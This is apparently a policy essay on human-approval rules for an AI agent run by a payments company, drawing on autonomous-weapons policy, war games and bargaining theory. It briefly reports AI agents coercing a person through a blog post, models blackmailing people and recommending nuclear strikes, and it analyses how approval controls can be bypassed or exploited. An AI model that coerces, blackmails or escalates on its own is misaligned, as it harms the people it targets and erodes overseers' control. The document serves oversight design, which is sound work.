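Under the four-question test, the blog post would have needed approval, because it left Shambaugh worse off. But the agent needed no special access to publish the post, so withholding credentials would not have stopped it from doing so. To block this kind of coercion, the payments company has to control what its agent says and to whom. It could require approval for messages to anyone except a named contact at the retailer. A threat to that contact could still get through, so the company would also need to check messages to the contact before they go out.

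### From permission to practice

Requiring human approval can block a threat or a reprisal if the agent has no way around it, but it can't make the agent do something better instead. Suppose, using the invented harm figures from earlier, that a needless pause does 1 unit of harm and failing to pause when the company needs it does 20, and that 100 of 1,000 incidents call for a pause.

| What the agent does | Total harm |
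|---|---|
| Never pauses | 2,000 |
| Pauses every time | 900 |
| Pauses in 90% of the incidents that call for it and 10% of the others | 290 |

Permission to pause doesn't help the company if its agent behaves as in the first row. With these numbers, simple code that paused at every incident would cut the harm by more than half. For short, harmless pauses, the company should probably start with such code and let the agent end a pause early when it sees good reason to. The code can't decide which demand to withdraw, so concessions still depend on the agent.

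The agent's instructions would therefore have to say what a good outcome is. They might give the agent a small budget for concessions and tell it that spending it to settle a dispute counts as success. Listing concessions among the agent's options isn't enough, since Payne's models had eight such options and used none of them. The company could also require every request to escalate to list the milder steps the agent has tried or explain why it tried none. An agent could invent an explanation, but the manager would at least know what to ask about.

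Small changes in wording are also worth testing. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike, three models recommended nuclear threats or strikes significantly more often, one by 8 percentage points, and no model did so significantly less often. An instruction such as "the company's survival is at stake" might have a similar effect on the payments agent.

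Asking the agent to write down who would be hurt might make it less likely to launch. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was far ahead in the English runs, it launched in 1 of the 13 runs where its reasoning used moral language and in 11 of the 17 where it didn't. But Touchent couldn't show that the language caused the restraint. The model may have mentioned civilians because it was already inclined not to launch.

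Training can work better than instructions if it teaches more than the right answers to a known test. Claw Times, another website that summarises Anthropic's post, says that Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped blackmailing people after training on scenarios like those in the test, but still misbehaved much more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. CalcSnippets reports that one form of training reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%, and that rewriting the training answers to include reasoning about values and ethics reduced it to 3%. This suggests training the payments agent on the reasons for backing down, using many kinds of dispute.

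None of that work measured whether a model will make a sensible concession. A model that has stopped blackmailing people may still refuse to drop a trivial claim. Training that rewarded every concession would have the opposite problem, because the agent would learn to give in to anyone who pressures it. Before relying on the agent, the company needs to measure how often it makes each error. This means running the same disputes many times, with and without a deadline, and including some that the agent is losing.

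## Human judgment over autonomous weapons and the cost of delay

A warship's crew may have less than a minute to stop an incoming missile, so several navies use guns that can find a missile and fire at it without waiting for a person. The plainest objection to requiring human approval is that people may die while the weapon waits for it. The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, in place since 2012, requires human judgment over the use of force but doesn't require a person to approve every shot.

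### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's policy, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, such as one aircraft or a particular tank formation.

Designers of both must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and the judgment need not come just before the weapon fires. A commander can exercise it by deciding where to switch a weapon on, what it may attack and how long it may run. The payments company's rule is stricter, because its manager has to consent to the particular act.

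Once an engagement has begun, the directive is much closer to the asymmetric rule. The weapon must finish within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". So it can stop by itself but needs a person's input to continue past those limits. An approval with an expiry time would put the same kind of time limit on the payments agent.

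The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons takes into account that holding fire can undermine a mission. It requires designers to minimise failures, but its glossary defines this as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives. Designers can't satisfy the requirement by "never engaging targets".

Formal approval comes long before anyone fires the weapon. Three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. The deputy secretary of defence can waive this review when there is an urgent military need. The officials approve a type of weapon rather than each attack, much as the payments company's directors might approve the agent's software before anyone installs it.

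### The exceptions for local defence

The most relevant exception to the senior review covers weapons that an operator supervises, that attack only equipment, and that defend an installation or vehicle with people in it. These weapons must be for local defence "to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". In a saturation attack, more missiles or drones arrive at once than the defenders can deal with one at a time.

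This exception waives only the senior review. The weapon must still allow appropriate human judgment, and its operator must be able to end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. The operator might not be able to do that if the engagement lasts a few seconds.

The conditions would make a decent template for a pre-authorised response.

| Condition in the directive | Equivalent for the payments company |
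|---|---|
| An operator supervises | The agent calls the manager as it acts, and she can stop it |
| Only materiel targets | The agent may block connections but not close anyone's account |
| Local defence | The agent acts only on its own network |
| Time-critical or saturation attack | The server will fail before she could answer |

Exceptions also tend to grow. The 2012 version exempted local defence only where people were on the site or platform under attack. The 2023 version added supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, and that clause doesn't repeat the condition about time-critical or saturation attacks. There may be good reasons to protect an expensive drone boat this way, but an exemption meant to save crews when there is no time to ask for approval now also covers machines, even when there may be time to ask.

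The directive would not apply to an agent that defends a network, even inside the Pentagon, because it excludes cyberspace capabilities. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, told DefenseScoop (2023) that several other policies governed cyber systems and that the department saw no need to add a cyber requirement to this one.

### A rewrite and a treaty, both unfinished

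In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the 2023 directive within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this puts the policy on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

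Human Rights Watch (2023) called the old policy an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. Senator Ruben Gallego was more worried about what a revision might remove. In his letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of any revision that sped up fielding, shortened testing, or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise human judgment. He also warned that the United States could lose access to bases in another country after one bad incident, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

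Congress may set its own requirements. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a detailed Senate draft and a less detailed House version that leaves more to the Pentagon. It describes the Senate draft's prospects in the full Congress as uncertain.

A policy can also be the only thing that keeps a person involved. Just Security points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and that armed forces field them as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. A commander in a hurry could order their use without human control.

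Written principles don't guarantee that projects will follow them either. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, surveyed officials responsible for 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four officials said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's responsible-AI tenets. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The tenets are guidance from 2021, separate from the directive, and some of the projects were at an early stage. But the office that teaches the tenets had filled only three of its ten authorised posts.

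No treaty yet specifies how much control humans must keep over autonomous weapons. A group of government experts has discussed the question in Geneva since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and member states gave it until the end of 2026 to draft elements of an agreement. Its working draft used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is about as open to interpretation as "appropriate levels". The group works by consensus, so a single government can hold up stricter wording.

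### A machine that can only say no

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, proposed putting the restraint inside the weapon. His *ethical governor*, which he set out in a 2007 technical report and later in a book, is software that sits between a robot's decision-making and its weapons:

1. The robot's ordinary control software proposes an attack.
2. The governor checks the attack against prohibitions drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. One violation blocks it.
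3. The governor checks whether the robot's orders actually require force. If they don't, the robot holds fire.
4. If the attack passes, the governor looks for a weapon and a firing position that keep the expected harm to civilians within limits.

Arkin and his colleagues demonstrated the governor in simulation. One scenario was based on a 2006 event in which an American drone filmed a large group of Taliban fighters at a funeral in Afghanistan and the US military decided not to fire. The simulated governor also blocked an attack, because the fighters were in a cemetery, which was protected under its stored rules.

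People could overrule the governor in either direction. Two people had to authorise the robot to fire after the governor had blocked it, much as two officers must turn their keys to launch a missile. But one operator could order the robot to hold fire without giving a reason.

This is probably the closest engineering precedent for the asymmetric rule. The big difference is that the robot can carry out an attack without asking anyone if the attack passes all the checks. The governor also checks only whether an attack is permitted and ordered, so it might approve a lawful strike that would wreck a ceasefire.

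A similar filter would suit the payments company for acts it has banned outright, such as wiping another firm's servers. The filter works immediately, and the manager would have fewer requests to review. But it would be no better than the agent at telling whether the retailer's machines had malfunctioned or an intruder had taken them over.

### War at machine speed

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by Wong and colleagues at the US research organisation RAND, uses a war game about a future conflict in East Asia to explore what happens when such systems face each other. The players acted for the United States, China and other countries in the region, all of which had widespread AI and autonomous forces. They could choose how much autonomy to give their systems, and they used this choice to signal resolve.

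The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. A player who delegates a decision makes it before knowing exactly what will happen. If something unexpected follows, the machine may respond before anyone can reconsider. Increasing autonomy as a signal makes this worse, because it removes time to think when the crisis is most dangerous.

The report also warned that machines would probably understand human signals less well than people do, especially signals of de-escalation. That is a problem for letting an agent back down alone. If the payments agent goes quiet, the retailer's agent might interpret the silence as a success, a crash or the start of something worse. So the payments agent should tell both the retailer's agent and a person at the retailer plainly that it has paused and why.

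A single exploratory game can show that an outcome is possible, but not how often it would happen. This one had no matching version in which people made every decision, so it can't separate the effect of speed from the effect of a tense scenario.

Newer games have come closer to making that comparison. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues had 214 national security experts play a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and compared their choices with those of simulated teams run by language models. The experts and models made broadly similar choices, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices shifted considerably when the researchers changed the scenario. In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, the models faced time limits within the story but didn't have to wait for anyone's approval. Neither study measured what is lost by waiting for approval.

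### How long can the agent wait?

The earlier example of 1,000 incidents gives a rough answer. Suppose a false escalation does 50 units of harm (*S*) and a missed response does 100 (*D*). The agent's mistakes then do 2,875 units of harm if it acts alone and 1,425 if a human must approve escalation. Requiring approval prevents 1,450 units of harm, as long as the manager answers instantly.

Waiting does extra harm only in the 40.5 hostile incidents where she approves a response, because a useful response arrives late only in those incidents. Requiring her approval therefore breaks even when waiting loses 35.8 (1,450 ÷ 40.5) of the 100 units that an immediate response would have saved in each one.

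If the harm accrues evenly over an hour, the agent reaches that point after about 21 minutes. If containment (steps to limit damage on the company's own side) prevents 80% of the harm during the wait, waiting a full hour loses only 20 units per incident, so no wait of up to an hour reverses the result.

| Average wait | Total harm with approval | With approval, if containment prevents 80% of the harm during the wait |
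|---|---|---|
| None | 1,425 | 1,425 |
| 5 minutes | 1,763 | 1,493 |
| 20 minutes | 2,775 | 1,695 |
| 30 minutes | 3,450 | 1,830 |
| 60 minutes | 5,475 | 2,235 |

Every figure in the last column is below the 2,875 units that the agent costs when it acts alone.

Real attacks seldom do harm so evenly. If half the harm comes in the first five minutes, as it might when an intruder is copying files, approval without containment breaks even in under four minutes. If the damage starts after half an hour and builds steadily until the end of the hour, the manager has about 40 minutes. The company therefore needs to estimate how quickly each kind of attack does damage, because a single time limit would be wrong for most of them.

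The average wait for approval can obscure long waits at night. Suppose half the incidents happen during working hours, when the manager takes 5 minutes to reply, and half at night, when she takes 40. Approval saves the company about 556 units during the day but loses it 625 at night. The company would do better to keep the rule during the day and use a different arrangement at night, such as a second approver in another time zone.

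Waiting can also have a benefit that the table leaves out, because the cause of a burst of bad traffic sometimes becomes clear on its own. With containment in place, a ten-minute wait adds 135 units of harm across all the incidents. The wait would offset that harm if it exposed three of the 9.5 false escalations that the manager would otherwise have approved.

The 80% figure needs care because *D* counts only the harm that escalating would have prevented. If the company has already subtracted the harm containment prevents, it can't subtract it again, and the limit is still 21 minutes.

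The result also depends on whether the containment lasts. Containment reduces the harm done while the agent waits, but if it goes on preventing 80% of the harm after the manager has decided, a counterattack has only 20 units left to save. Requiring approval then leads to a loss of 665 units before any delay, compared with 1,000 for never escalating. Once the average wait exceeds about 25 minutes, never escalating leads to the smaller loss.

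### Where containment ends

Guidance for companies already allows software to contain a cyberattack by itself. The 2024 version of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's Cybersecurity Framework lists automatic containment by antivirus programs, operating systems and network devices as an example of good incident response.

The US Department of Justice advises victims of cyber incidents not to access, damage or impair another system that appears to be involved in an attack. Doing so is probably illegal whatever the motive, and the system may belong to another victim. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 similarly protected certain defensive measures, but not those that destroy, enter without authorisation or substantially harm a system whose owner hasn't consented. Congress gave that law an expiry date, so a company should check that it is still in force before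 relying on its protection.

Ownership and consent make a clear boundary, and an agent can usually tell which machines its company owns. But this boundary doesn't quite match the one in the asymmetric rule, which separates de-escalation from escalation.

| Act by the payments agent | Under the legal guidance | Under the asymmetric rule |
|---|---|---|
| Isolates an infected office laptop | Containment | Agent may act alone |
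| Blocks the retailer at the company's own firewall | Containment | Human approves, because the retailer loses service |
| Deletes malware from the retailer's server with its consent | Permitted | Human approves, because the company can't undo it alone |
| Deletes the malware without consent | Unauthorised access | Forbidden, since approval wouldn't make it legal |

The second row affects the break-even time because blocking the retailer may be the company's most effective containment, and the agent can't do it until a human approves. If the steps the agent may take alone prevent only 40% of the harm, waiting loses up to 60 units an hour, and approval breaks even at about 36 minutes.

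The company could shorten that wait by agreeing with the retailer, before any dispute, that either may block the other for ten minutes when traffic passes a certain level. The block would then no longer deprive the retailer of service it was entitled to, and both companies would know what it meant. Businesses that deal with each other every day can easily make such an agreement, but the company would not have one with a stranger.

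### Permission in advance

Armed forces handle urgent threats partly through standing rules of engagement, which apply without a fresh order. Under the American rules, a unit's commander has the right and the obligation to defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. When time and circumstances permit, the unit should warn the other side and give it a chance to withdraw.

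Two incidents in the Persian Gulf, a missed response and then a false escalation, show how hard it is to set such rules. In May 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate USS *Stark* and killed 37 sailors. The ship's rules already allowed it to defend itself, but the crew had left its automatic anti-missile gun on standby. The US military then made it clearer that captains did not have to wait for the first shot. In July 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard.

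The payments company should tie pre-authorised responses to hostile acts rather than hostile intent, because an observer can usually record an act but has to guess at somebody's plans. "The retailer's requests have crashed a server" is a usable condition, but "the retailer appears to be preparing an attack" would require the agent to make the judgment that the rule was meant to take away from it.

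Even a condition that looks technical can be too loose. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both airmen. The battery's computer had identified the plane as a radar-homing missile, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the criteria for identifying such missiles were very broad, because they covered missiles from all over the world rather than just those Iraq might have used. It also found that the computer would probably have reclassified the plane if the crew had waited, since the plane's path was changing.

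Loosening the conditions for pre-authorisation covers more justified proposals, but also many more unjustified ones. In the 1,000-incident example, if the manager takes 20 minutes to answer and the company has no containment, a narrow pre-authorisation covers 20 of the agent's 45 justified proposals and only one of its 47.5 unjustified ones. A broad one covers 40 justified proposals and 40 unjustified ones. In both cases, the manager decides the rest.

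| | Escalations with no human decision at the time | False escalations | Missed responses | Harm from waiting | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent acts alone | 92.5 | 47.5 | 5 | 0 | 2,875 |
| Human approves everything | 0 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 1,350 | 2,775 |
| Narrow pre-authorisation | 21 | 10.3 | 7.5 | 750 | 2,015 |
| Broad pre-authorisation | 80 | 41.5 | 5.5 | 150 | 2,775 |

The narrow version cuts the total by more than a quarter compared with asking about everything. The broad version almost eliminates the waiting but brings back most of the false escalations, so its total is no better than with no pre-authorisation. It also leaves very little of the rule, because a human makes the decision at the time in only 6 of the 86 escalations. The company could still tell an auditor that a manager had approved all 86.

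A company is likely to drift toward the broad version, because each slow answer gives someone a reason to add another exception, and nobody sees the false escalations that slow answers prevented. It could slow the drift by setting an expiry date on every pre-authorisation and tracking the share of escalations that went ahead without anyone deciding at the time. If that share keeps rising, the company should acknowledge that the manager is supervising an autonomous agent.

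### When nobody answers

The easiest way to shorten the wait is to have more people on call. If each of two managers answers within five minutes 80% of the time, independently, and the agent contacts both at once, it gets an answer within five minutes 96% of the time. It should act on the first answer, whether yes or no. Otherwise, it could get around one manager's refusal by asking the other.

Eventually a request will go unanswered, and under the asymmetric rule the agent then does nothing further. That default seems wrong at first in this example, because about 49% of the agent's proposals are justified and, with *S* at 50 and *D* at 100, escalation is worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack exceeds 33%. If requests time out in less than about 28 minutes, treating silence as approval would do less harm on average than treating it as refusal.

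The answer changes once the company has a narrow pre-authorisation, because the clearest attacks no longer reach the manager and only 25 of the 71.5 proposals that do are justified. Silence should then count as a no if the time-out is longer than about four minutes. Treating silence as a yes is also a poor substitute for pre-authorisation, because it approves proposals regardless of how clear the evidence is, and somebody who wants the agent to escalate could get a yes by keeping the manager off the phone.

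The Pentagon recently faced a slower version of this problem when approving equipment that shoots down drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 memorandum in which the defence secretary told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. If an approving authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's office. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation. The memorandum covers how systems get into service and doesn't change the rules for using them. In November, Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the secretary had issued a corrected version.

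Under the September terms, an unanswered request goes to someone more senior and doesn't count as approved. The payments company could copy this rule with a limit of five minutes instead of 30 days. It should be more careful about copying the signed explanation, because a tired manager will tend to approve if refusing takes paperwork and approving takes one click. Asking for one sentence of reasons for either decision would avoid that.

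Approving an escalation late can do more harm than not approving it at all. An hour into the attack there may be nothing left to prevent, but a false escalation would still do its full 50 units of harm. In the even-harm example, the manager should approve at the start if she thinks an attack is at least 33% likely. That threshold rises to 50% after half an hour and 83% after 54 minutes. Each request should therefore show how much harm a response could still prevent. When a request expires, the agent should keep its containment in place, cancel the request, and send a new one only if the evidence has changed.

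## How an opponent could exploit the rule

The calculations so far have treated attacks as something that happens to the payments company at a fixed rate. But an opponent who has dealt with the company's agent for a few weeks could work out that it backs down alone and asks before it hits back, and could plan around both habits. The opponent might be the retailer, an intruder on the retailer's machines, or a stranger who wants money. Any of them could try to:

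- finish an attack before the approver answers
- keep each harmful act so small that nobody seeks approval to answer it
- demand one concession after another
- provoke pauses until the agent does hardly any work

An opponent can exploit the need for approval with fast or small attacks, and the agent's freedom to back down with repeated demands or provoked pauses. The manager may not hear about the demands or pauses, because the agent has no reason to call her.

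### How often the manager has to say yes

Let *G* be what an opponent would gain from an attack, *d* the probability that the company detects it, *a* the probability that the manager then approves retaliation, and *P* what the retaliation would cost the opponent. On average, the attack doesn't pay if:

*d* × *a* × *P* > *G*

If the company detects 90% of attacks, and the opponent gains 4 units from an attack and loses 10 if the company retaliates, the manager has to approve retaliation for more than 4 ÷ (0.9 × 10), or about 44%, of detected attacks to make attacking unprofitable.

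That isn't a demanding standard. An agent that retaliated every time without asking would deter attacks worth up to 9 units. In the example of 1,000 incidents, the manager granted 90% of justified requests, which would deter attacks worth up to 8.1 units. So the company loses very little deterrence if the manager answers promptly and judges well, but an opponent who can push her approval rate down could weaken it.

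The company could try to make up for a low approval rate with a harsher penalty. Doubling *P* to 20 halves the required approval rate to 22%. But a manager will hesitate longer over a response that is twice as harsh, and a false escalation would do more damage.

*P* also measures only the attacker's losses. An intruder who has taken over the retailer's machines may not care if the payments company disconnects the retailer, in which case *P* is close to zero and no approval rate will deter him. The company then has to rely on containment. An opponent also acts on its own guess about *a*. If the manager has never approved retaliation, a new opponent may guess that she never will.

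### Attacks that finish first

Suppose the retailer's agent needs 15 minutes to copy fraud data that the retailer hasn't paid for, and the manager takes 20 minutes to answer. She can't stop the copying, but she can still penalize the retailer for it, and waiting until the next morning doesn't make the penalty any weaker.

However, she may no longer want to approve a response. She will turn down most late requests if she considers only how much harm a response could still prevent, which is what the earlier advice about late approvals told her to do. If she approves only 30% of them, the expected penalty is 0.9 × 0.3 × 10 = 2.7, so an attacker who gains 4 still comes out ahead. Her caution avoids pointless retaliation tonight, but it rewards anyone who can finish an attack in 15 minutes.

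The company can avoid this by having the agent make two separate requests. The request to stop an attack should expire once the attack is over, while the request to charge the retailer for what it took, under a clause in their contract, can wait until the manager has slept and read the logs. She would still have to approve the charge, because it leaves the retailer worse off, but the retailer would no longer gain by acting quickly. For attacks that are both fast and unmistakable, the company could also authorise a response in advance.

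None of this helps much against a stranger, because a stranger has no contract with the company and suing one may cost more than the company could recover.

### Attacks that stay small

The economist Thomas Schelling described small-step tactics in *Arms and Influence* (1966), using the example of a child whose parents tell him not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank and puts his feet in. Then he stands up, which puts no more of him in the water than before, and starts to wade. No single step seems worth an argument, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

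An opponent of the payments company could take 0.5 units at a time instead of 4 at once. For instance, the retailer's agent might send slightly more requests than the contract allows, leaving the payments company to pay for the extra processing. Something so minor would rarely lead to a request for approval to retaliate, let alone approval, so suppose the company retaliates against only 2% of the steps it detects. The expected penalty for each step is then 0.9 × 0.02 × 10, or 0.18, which is less than the 0.5 units the opponent gains.

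After eight steps the opponent has its 4 units, against an expected loss of 1.44, and it has no reason to stop there. After 20 steps it has taken 10 units, more than twice what the single attack would have brought, against an expected loss of 3.6. There is about a 70% chance that it has lost nothing by then.

The company can fix this by having the agent keep a running total of the harm from the retailer's overruns. When the total reaches 2 units, the agent asks the manager to respond to the total instead of the latest step. Suppose she then approves 60% of the time, as she might for a single act that did as much damage. The expected penalty is 0.6 × 10, or 6 units. The retailer has gained only about 2.2 units by then, slightly more than the recorded total because the company misses one step in ten. The retailer can therefore expect to lose more than it gains by going past the limit.

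A clever opponent will stop one step short of the limit, so it matters what happens to the total afterwards. If the agent resets it on the first of each month, the opponent can take about 1.7 units every month, or 20 a year. If the agent never reduces it, a retailer whose systems occasionally malfunction will eventually reach the limit through honest mistakes. A reasonable compromise is to reduce the total each month by the harm that honest faults normally cause. If that is 0.5 units, an opponent can still take 0.5 a month indefinitely by disguising its overruns as faults, and the company will probably have to accept that loss.

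The agent also needs a fixed baseline. If it compares today's traffic with yesterday's, each overrun becomes part of the baseline, and the next one looks as small as the last. It should measure from the contract, or from a date before the dispute began. It should also keep a total for each kind of harm, whoever seems to have caused it, because otherwise an opponent could spread the steps across several accounts.

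### A negotiator who is free to say yes

In "An Essay on Bargaining" (1956), Schelling argued that a negotiator can gain by being unable to concede, which suggests that the asymmetric rule gives the agent the wrong powers. In one of his examples, a house is worth $20,000 to the buyer and $16,000 to anyone else, so any price in between would suit both sides better than no sale. If the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 for paying more than $16,000, and the seller can see that he has, the seller has little choice but to accept $16,000.

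Limits on a negotiator's authority can have the same effect as the bet. Schelling pointed out that if American officials are free to make the best deal they can, foreign governments may hold out, expecting the officials to give way. If Congress has fixed the American position by law and won't meet again in time to change it, the officials can't give way, and the foreign governments know it. A company can also send an agent whose instructions are hard to change, as long as the other side can see that they are.

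Under the asymmetric rule, the payments agent can agree to a demand on the spot but can't threaten anything in return without human approval. It can't truthfully say, as a salesperson can, that concessions need a manager's approval. An opponent who knows the rule only has to persuade the software, and can try as many arguments as it likes.

Schelling's tactic is risky because if both sides bind themselves to positions that don't overlap, neither can accept a deal that both would prefer to no deal. He was also describing bargains over who gets the larger share of something, whereas the payments company may mainly want the bad traffic to stop before a server crashes. An agent with no power to concede would bargain better but might be worse at ending the conflict. For ordinary commercial claims, though, the company probably has more to lose from conceding too much than from a stalemate, so Schelling's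 advice suits it better than the rule does.

### Fifty demands a day

A defender of the rule could reply that the agent needs freedom only over small concessions, so the company can set a cap. Suppose the agent may settle any complaint for up to $200. This relaxes the four-question test, because the company can't on its own take back a payment, but the manager doesn't have to approve every small refund.

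An opponent who makes 50 demands a day and receives $200 for each one collects $10,000 a day, even though every payment is within the limit. A cap of $1,000 a day limits the loss to five payments. The cap can apply to each opponent or to all opponents together, but neither version is enough alone.

| Limit on the agent | Cost of 50 demands in a day | What the opponent can still do |
|---|---|---|
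| $200 for each payment | $10,000 | Keep asking |
| The same, and $1,000 a day for each opponent | $1,000 | Open ten accounts and collect $10,000 |
| The same, and $1,000 a day for everyone together | $1,000 | Use up the money before anyone with an honest complaint gets any |

A daily cap also slows the loss but doesn't end it. An opponent who collects $1,000 every day takes $365,000 in a year. An additional limit of $5,000 a year for each opponent would stop this after five days, but it might turn away a retailer that has had an unlucky year.

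After the fifth payment, the agent should refuse further demands. A refusal needs no approval, because it leaves the opponent no worse off than before it asked. Sending the other 45 demands to the manager would also make it easy for the opponent to flood her with requests. She can read one summary at the end of the day instead. The cap also restores some of Schelling's advantage, since the agent can truthfully say it has no authority to pay more. The company probably shouldn't announce the cap, because everyone would ask for the full amount, though a patient opponent can discover it by counting payments.

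Even then, small concessions cost the company money by encouraging false complaints. If a complaint costs $5 to write and send, complaining pays whenever the chance of getting $200 is above 2.5%, and software can write complaints for much less than $5. Asking for a transaction number that the agent can check would raise the cost of a false complaint far more than the cost of an honest one. If people learn that the agent pays whoever complains, the company may also face more demands in later disputes with others.

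So the reply works for concessions that the company can measure in money. It turns an open-ended loss into a known expense that the company can budget for.

### Threats that nobody can call off

Schelling's reasoning about tied hands applies to threats too. In the game of chicken, two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window while the other watches can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested whether handing a nuclear threat to a machine works the same way. If it does, a rule that keeps a human in charge of threats weakens them.

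Respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. At first, President Putin only warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. Respondents then read a version in which he threatened to answer any such attack by launching at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries. In one form of this threat, people would decide whether to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if it detected NATO missiles or aircraft, and British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system was on.

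The researchers presented the scenario to two samples of the British public and a group of Members of Parliament. The table compares the automated threat with the same threat under human control.

| Effect of automating the threat | Public, September 2023 (800 people) | Public, February 2024 (about 1,060) | MPs, October 2024 (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry it out | Up 12.3 points | Up | Up 0.6 points, not significant |
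| Willingness to defy it | Down; 20% strongly opposed defying it, against 10.9% | Down, but not significant | About 9 points fewer in favour of defying it |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Up by more than 13 points | Up | Up 1.6 points, not significant |

Schwartz and Horowitz call the evidence for automated threats "somewhat inconsistent". People in the first public sample read that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The second sample didn't read that sentence, and automation no longer had a statistically significant effect on willingness to defy the threat. The MPs were more willing to back down from an automated threat, even though they thought Russia was barely more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer, or thought backing down would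 be easier to justify to voters.

Making the threat explicit had a more consistent effect than automating it. In the first sample, 35% thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied the vague warning, and 56% thought so after an explicit nuclear threat. Support for defying Putin fell from 54% to 45%. Explicit threats also changed opinion among the MPs, although most of the effects were modest. A human can make a threat explicit as well as a machine can, so the payments company keeps this advantage under the asymmetric rule. But explicit threats also made the public see Russia as more dangerous and want more military spending. Reactions like these can start a spiral, and the company would face the same risk.

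In contrast to the automation result, the war game at RAND suggested that manned systems may deter better than unmanned ones, perhaps because a government finds it harder to ignore an attack that kills its people. But the two studies looked at different things, since a warship with a crew can carry an automatic launcher and an unmanned drone can wait for a human's order. RAND also found that replacing manned systems with unmanned ones may not look like a weaker commitment. Neither study gives the company much reason to think that opponents would believe its manager's threats less than its agent's.

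One weakness of the rule is that the agent can still back down after the manager has made a threat. An opponent who ignores her and pressures the agent may get it to withdraw the threat an hour later. For the few threats she makes deliberately, the company could let only her withdraw them before a date she sets. This departs from the asymmetric rule and slows a retreat if the evidence changes overnight, so she should use it sparingly.

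### Cars that always give way

Self-driving cars are a civilian example of machines that people expect to back down. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to analyze who yields at crossings, and concludes that pedestrians will be able to behave with impunity because the cars avoid risk. Millard-Ball's own summary, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), explains that pedestrians today give way even when they have priority, because the driver may be drunk or distracted. If they know that a self-driving car will detect them and stop, they can step out whenever it has room to brake.

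He didn't think this had to be bad. City planners could fence pedestrians in to keep traffic moving, or they could give people on foot more of the street. But passengers stuck behind the pedestrians would lose time, and the payments company is like those passengers.

Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, worked out how a car should behave around a pedestrian if it is to make progress. Their model divides the road into squares and time into turns. On each turn, the car and the pedestrian each choose to move one square or two. Slowing down loses time, but if neither slows down they collide, which is far worse. Under the best strategy, each becomes more likely to yield as they get closer, but never certain to. If the car can signal its intentions only through its position, it must therefore accept some chance of a collision.

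Few companies would want to defend that in court. *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (2022), a review of this research, raises the possibility of a smaller penalty for people who get in the car's way, and later work suggests that coming uncomfortably close to them might be enough. The payments company could use the same idea against small-step attacks. A fee of 0.6 units for every detected overrun has an expected cost of 0.54 units, more than the 0.5 units gained from each overrun. The fee therefore deters overruns that a penalty of 10 units, imposed 2% of the time, did not. The manager could approve the fee once, in advance, and the retailer could agree to it in the contract.

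*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) tested the strategy on a real vehicle. Twenty-seven volunteers each crossed its path 20 times. For safety, the vehicle moved at 0.2 metres per second, the volunteers had to take tiny steps, and a passenger held down a switch that cut the power if he let go. The pedestrians won 57% of the contested moments. That figure is weak evidence of who would win on a street, because the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point closer after a pedestrian won and further away after a loss, to keep the contests close. The study also didn't compare the vehicle with a car that always yields.

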